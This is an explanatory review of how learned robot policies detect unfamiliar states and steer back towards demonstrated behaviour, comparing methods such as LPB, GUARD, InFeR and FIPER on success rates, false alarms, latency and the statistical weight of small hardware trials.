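A density model can show that a state is rare, but the robot also needs to know which movement leads to a more common one. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, solved this problem for a robot arm watched by a fixed camera. They trained a network E to turn each image into a point in three-dimensional space, such that

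E(next image) = E(image) + action.

Each action is a small displacement of the gripper, so the point follows the gripper's position, and any direction in the space corresponds to a movement the arm can make. The space must have few dimensions, so that the density is easy to estimate, and must not depend on where the objects are. Six recordings of the arm moving, totaling 1,741 steps, were enough to train E.

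Another network estimates the density ρ of gripper positions in the demonstrations. Its inputs are the first image of the attempt, which shows where the object is, and whether the gripper is open. The recovery action, η · ∇ρ, is a step in the direction that increases the density fastest, and η scales the step. The arm carries out a weighted average of this action and the task policy's action, with more weight on the task policy where the density is higher.

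The formula as written gives a very small gradient far from familiar states, where the robot most needs guidance. For a single bell curve, the gradient three standard deviations from the centre is about an eighteenth of its value at one standard deviation, and at five it is about 1/33,000 of that value. The gradient of ln ρ would instead grow with distance. The density also contains no information about obstacles, so following its gradient could lead the robot into one.

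The arm had to pick up a small bin and drop it into a larger one. It succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without the recovery action and 11 of 20 with it. When the researchers first pushed the gripper in a random direction, the recovery action raised success from 10% to 70%. On another task, in which the arm had to insert the gripper's tip into an object and push it, the recovery action raised success only from 20% to 25%. The arm blends the recovery action smoothly with the policy's own action, so there is no separate alarm for unfamiliar states whose errors could be counted. The method also covers only actions that move the gripper without rotating it.

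### Predicting where the actions lead

In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) removed the restriction to simple displacements with a system, LPB, that learns to predict the effects of a sequence of actions. LPB's two main parts learn from different data.

The base policy is a diffusion policy trained only on good demonstrations. It starts with a random sequence of actions and refines it in many small steps until it resembles something the expert would do. Its first layers, called the encoder, turn each camera image into a list of numbers, z.

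The dynamics model d predicts the z that the robot will reach after a sequence of actions A. It learns from the demonstrations and from attempts by half-trained versions of the base policy, including failures. These attempts need no human labels or corrections. The policy itself does not train on them, because adding them lowered its success on all five simulated benchmarks, from 65% to 50% in one case.

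During use, LPB does the following at each decision:

1. It encodes the current image as z and finds the nearest expert state z*. The unfamiliarity score is δ(z) = ‖z − z*‖².
2. If δ(z) is at or below a threshold τ, the base policy acts unaltered.
3. If δ(z) is above τ, LPB corrects the draft actions A during the last few refinement steps, usually ten. The dynamics model predicts the state ẑ = d(z, A) that the draft would lead to, and LPB changes A in the direction that lowers δ(ẑ).
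4. The robot carries out the first 8 to 16 actions, then looks again.

Each refinement step subtracts some of the noise ε that the policy detects in the draft. The correction replaces ε with

ε + η · √(1 − ᾱ) · ∇δ(ẑ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to A, η sets the strength of the correction, and 1 − ᾱ is the share of noise expected at that step. The paper prints a minus sign before η, but under the usual convention that would push the robot away from the expert's states.

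Sun and Song used only a fifth of the available demonstrations for most of the simulated tests. The table gives success rates, each averaged over three saved versions of the policy and 50 starting conditions.

| Simulated task | Base policy | Retrained on its own successes | LPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 68% | 79% | 85% |
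| Hang a tool on a frame | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Ten household tasks | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The correction stopped helping when either of two parts was changed. The first variation adjusted the actions directly by gradient descent, without the base policy's refinement steps. Success on the hanging task fell to 26%, about the same as with no correction, because this produced actions that neither network had learned to handle. The robot therefore has to use fairly familiar actions to get back to familiar states. The second variation replaced the policy's own encoder with one trained to reproduce images. Success on the hammer task fell from 85% to 68%, again matching the uncorrected policy. Images can differ from the demonstrations in ways that don't matter to the task, and a distance that counts those differences guides the correction poorly.

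Sun and Song first tested LPB on a physical robot, using a publicly available base policy that rotates a cup and places it on a saucer. They ran 20 trials per method from ordinary starting positions and 20 from positions where the wrist camera saw neither object. LPB matched the base policy from the ordinary positions and did much better when the camera saw neither object. In one pair of runs, the base policy kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit, while LPB tilted the camera down until the table came into view. On a harder task, threading a belt around two pulleys, LPB raised the success rate from 55% to 75% over 40 trials per method.

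When the researchers set τ too low, false alarms triggered the correction, which could hold the robot among familiar states and stop it from finishing, especially when it had to insert the hook on the hanging task. The simulated hopper with a strict density threshold had stood still for the same reason. When they set τ too high, the correction came too rarely to help. They found the best values by trial, and these ranged from 1.1 to 5 across the simulated tasks.

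Sun and Song say that LPB corrects only short-term, local deviations. It also evaluates a sequence of actions by one predicted moment, so it lacks the long-horizon guarantee of a Lyapunov density model. Collecting the data requires letting half-trained policies make mistakes. The belt task took 400 such attempts, which is acceptable at a workbench but would be dangerous on a street.

### Adding up future unfamiliarity

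Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, a paper from November, look further ahead by treating unfamiliarity as a cost in reinforcement learning. Let U(s′) be an anomaly score for the next state, which is high when the state is unlike the demonstrations. The reward for each step is

−(ln U(s′) − μ)/σ + task reward,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln U in the base policy's own attempts. The task reward only records whether the robot has succeeded, and GUARD rescales it in the same way so that neither part dominates. Five value networks learn the discounted sum of these rewards. While the frozen base policy refines its actions, GUARD pushes them in the direction that raises the networks' average estimate minus half their standard deviation. The subtraction discourages actions on which the networks disagree.

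GUARD adds up unfamiliarity along a route, while a Lyapunov density model limits its worst value, so the two can select different routes. Suppose one route has nine average steps and one step whose unfamiliarity is 5 standard deviations above average, while another has ten steps that are each 1 standard deviation above average. Ignoring the discount, the totals are 5 and 10, so GUARD selects the first route. A Lyapunov density model would select the second, because its worst step is less unfamiliar.

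A simulated robot hand attempted four tasks, including hammering and opening a door. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

| Method | Normal conditions | Noise added to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 41% |
| LPB | 64% | 47% |
| Value networks with task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Direct steering towards low anomaly | 72% | 52% |
| DynaGuide, which steers predicted outcomes towards the goal | 75% | 60% |
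| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

LPB uses no task reward, so its comparison with GUARD is uneven. The third and fourth rows are more informative because they show that neither the task reward nor the anomaly score achieves much alone. On one task, in which the hand moves a ball to a target under noise, GUARD raised success from 45% to 79%, but its successful runs were less familiar, with an average anomaly score of 62 compared with 25 for the base policy. These averages cover only successful runs, so part of the rise may come from difficult runs that the base policy would have failed.

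For the hardware trials, GUARD trained only in simulation, on about 7,000 attempts. A real 16-joint robot hand then manipulated a screwdriver, with 20 trials per method on each task.

| Task | Success, base → GUARD | Dropped, base → GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Keep turning the screwdriver | 20% → 60% | 80% → 25% |
| Turn it upright, palm down | 70% → 95% | 30% → 5% |
| Turn it upright, palm up | 30% → 10% | 5% → 20% |

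With the palm up, the screwdriver often rotated partway through the movement, which rarely happened in the simulator. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the value networks couldn't predict this rotation and so gave poor corrections. Steering towards familiar states made the robot perform worse because the networks had learned how to return to those states in a simulator with different physics.

### When avoiding a person causes the problem

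In most of these trials the robot strays by accident. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, also from November, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) study an arm that leaves its familiar path on purpose. The arm moves objects around a table and has to dodge anyone who reaches into its workspace, but its 100 demonstrations include no interruptions. A successful dodge therefore puts the arm in a position that the demonstrations don't cover.

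Their system puts a separate controller below the learned policy. Sensors on the arm detect nearby objects through changes in the electric field, with an error of about 20 mm. They detected a sheet of glass and an object hidden behind the arm, both of which a depth camera missed. As something approaches, the controller gives more weight to moving away and less to following the policy's target. LPB then guides the arm back once its unfamiliarity score exceeds the threshold.

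The original recipe for training LPB's dynamics model uses mistakes by half-trained policies, which differ from the positions that a dodge produces. Son and colleagues therefore recorded real dodges, with a person guiding the arm whenever it couldn't resume by itself. They tested recovery from eight positions that the arm might reach after a dodge, with ten trials at each:

| Recovery method | Task completed |
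|---|---|
| None | 20 of 80 |
| LPB trained on half-trained policies' attempts | 51 of 80 |
| LPB trained on recorded dodges | 73 of 80 |

These figures measure how often the arm resumes its task, not how often it avoids a person. For moving obstacles, Son and colleagues show only representative runs. When the arm stopped, the obstacle stayed within range and time ran out. When it dodged without recovery, it later hit the workspace in one run and dropped its object in another. The full system finished the task both times.

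Stopping can work well if the person moves on. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, slow the robot along its planned path instead of letting it swerve. The robot then passes through the same positions as in training, only later, so it needs no recovery. In simulation and three real tasks with people, this preserved the policy's success rate, which beat that of swerving methods by up to 68%. A delivery robot could brake in the same way for a pedestrian crossing its path, but it would need another plan for one who stays in the way.

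Son and colleagues' design also addresses a danger the other systems mostly ignore: the familiar path may now have a person in it. The unfamiliarity score measures resemblance to the demonstrations, not whether the way back is clear. In their system, LPB only supplies a target, and the controller with the proximity sensors determines how the arm moves. This is safer than letting the recovery policy command the motors directly, but there were too few runs with moving obstacles to show how reliably it works.

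### Turning away, backing up and asking for help

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) applies the loop to navigation, the closest case to the delivery robot. The policy learned to follow paths from 30 hours of remote-controlled driving. InFeR retrains the policy to compress each image into a random code, and penalizes the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution. Familiar images then have a low divergence, and an image with an unusually high one counts as unfamiliar.

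The program also traces which parts of the image contributed most to the high score and divides the image into left, centre and right. If those parts are on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the images still look unfamiliar after a set number of attempts, it stops and calls a person.

The team tested this on a four-legged Spot robot, with 20 trials for each kind of problem. They also tested a version that chose its recovery moves at random. They timed each trial from the first detection to recovery or a call for help.

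| Problem | Detected | Handled by InFeR | Handled by random moves | InFeR's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera goes black (should call) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 s |
| Dead end (should call) | 20 | 19 | 15 | 11.3 s |
| Cluttered spot with a way out | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7.3 s |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 18 | 17 | 11 | 2.2 s |

Locating the problem helps most when an obstacle is moving, because a wrong turn leaves little time for another try. In the cluttered spots, location errors sometimes steered the robot back into the place it was trying to leave. In one long run, the robot covered a 300-metre route from an indoor plaza through a park without human help, recovering three times, at some clutter, a corner and a railing, though this was a single demonstration.

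Asking for help only after repeated failure saves a helper's time but delays the call. When the cameras go black, the robot spends five seconds trying to recover blind. A designer could easily make an exception for that case. Backing up is also safe only if the path behind is still clear, and the robot's cameras cover only 140 degrees. On a pavement, someone might have stepped into the space it just left.

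### False alarms and false reassurance

All these systems need a threshold for "unfamiliar". Designers often set it with conformal prediction, which calibrates the threshold on successful runs. For example, they can record the highest unfamiliarity score in each of ten successful runs and use the largest of the ten as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1 in 11. Ten runs therefore can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. The guarantee also doesn't cover changed conditions, where the robot may succeed despite seeing many new things.

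In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) measured how often unfamiliar runs fail. They used three simulated tasks and two real ones, and altered the objects in some runs. Their method, FIPER, uses two warning signs: a series of unfamiliar images and high uncertainty in the policy's proposed actions. The results below are averages over all five tasks.

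| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures flagged | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, strict thresholds | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs, looser thresholds | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign, one constant threshold for each | 93% | 57% |
| Either sign, looser thresholds | 100% | 95% |

Suppose a delivery robot fails on 5% of its trips and has the error rates in the second row. In 1,000 trips, it would flag about 46 of the 50 failures and about 330 of the 950 successes, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. A helper who answered every alarm might soon stop taking them seriously.

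Simpler measures did worse. A score based on the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar images, similar to LPB's score, flagged 76% of successful runs. The anomaly score that GUARD uses had an average balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The score came from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), whose best detectors averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. GUARD may tolerate a noisy score better than an alarm would, because it uses the score as a continuous cost instead of making a yes-or-no decision. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes using a model that processes images and text to check each anomaly and discard harmless ones, such as a changed background.

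A low score can also be falsely reassuring. In one of Son and colleagues' runs without guidance, the score settled at 8, below the threshold of 10, but the arm still failed to complete its task. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, similarly warn that safety filters that predict danger with a learned model of the world can confidently classify a risky new situation as safe. To prevent this, they treat the model's uncertainty as a possible hazard and plan to avoid it. This doesn't help with hazards that are well represented in the training data but caused no accidents during the demonstrations, such as a shortcut close to traffic.

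### How long a correction takes

A correct warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) is a system that predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions and picks the best. On a fast graphics card, the policy takes 0.08 seconds to propose actions, the predictions take 0.59 and the scoring takes 0.37. Each decision therefore takes about a second, roughly 13 times as long as without steering, and a robot moving at walking pace would cover about a metre and a half before it was made. The developers expect to speed this up considerably. Even with more time, the system can't recover if none of the candidates makes progress.

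LPB saves time by correcting the policy only in unfamiliar states, and then only during the last few refinement steps. FIPER needs little extra computation, but its alarm is slightly delayed because it adds up scores over several decisions to avoid reacting to a single odd image. Römer and colleagues found that judging each moment separately flagged most successful runs as failures.

### What a few dozen trials can show

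Hardware trials expose errors that a simulator can't, because the simulator and the policy may share the same mistaken physics. GUARD's failure with the palm up is the clearest example. But each trial takes time and someone has to reset the objects, so the samples are small. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials. The work on detecting failures without failure data used 50 runs for its robot tasks and 2,000 for its simulated ones.

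The table shows the results of Fisher's exact test for several of the hardware comparisons. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good and the trials were independent.

| Trial | Without the method | With it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin into bin, Reichlin and colleagues | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11% |
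| Belt around pulleys, Sun and Song | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 10% |
| Turning the screwdriver, Gupta and colleagues | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 2% |
| Upright, palm down, Gupta and colleagues | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| Upright, palm up, Gupta and colleagues | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 24% |

Only the screwdriver-turning result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the gains are more believable together than separately, because most point the same way and agree with larger simulated tests. Sun and Song also used the same starting positions for both methods, which makes their comparison somewhat stronger than the significance test assumes. Son and colleagues' 80 trials per method may be weaker evidence than 80 independent trials, because they came from only eight positions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials with a shared set-up may not be independent. It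 also calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

The choice of starting state matters as much as the number of trials. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that starts robots partway through a task that has already gone wrong. They found that a policy's success from normal starting states did not determine how well it recovered. A developer who tests only from normal starts could therefore choose a policy that rarely makes mistakes but can't recover from them.

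Small samples are least informative about rare accidents. InFeR called for help in all 20 trials with a blacked-out camera, but by the survey's calculation, this shows only that the true success rate is probably above 83%. At an 83% success rate, a delivery robot whose camera blacked out once a month would fail to call for help about twice a year.
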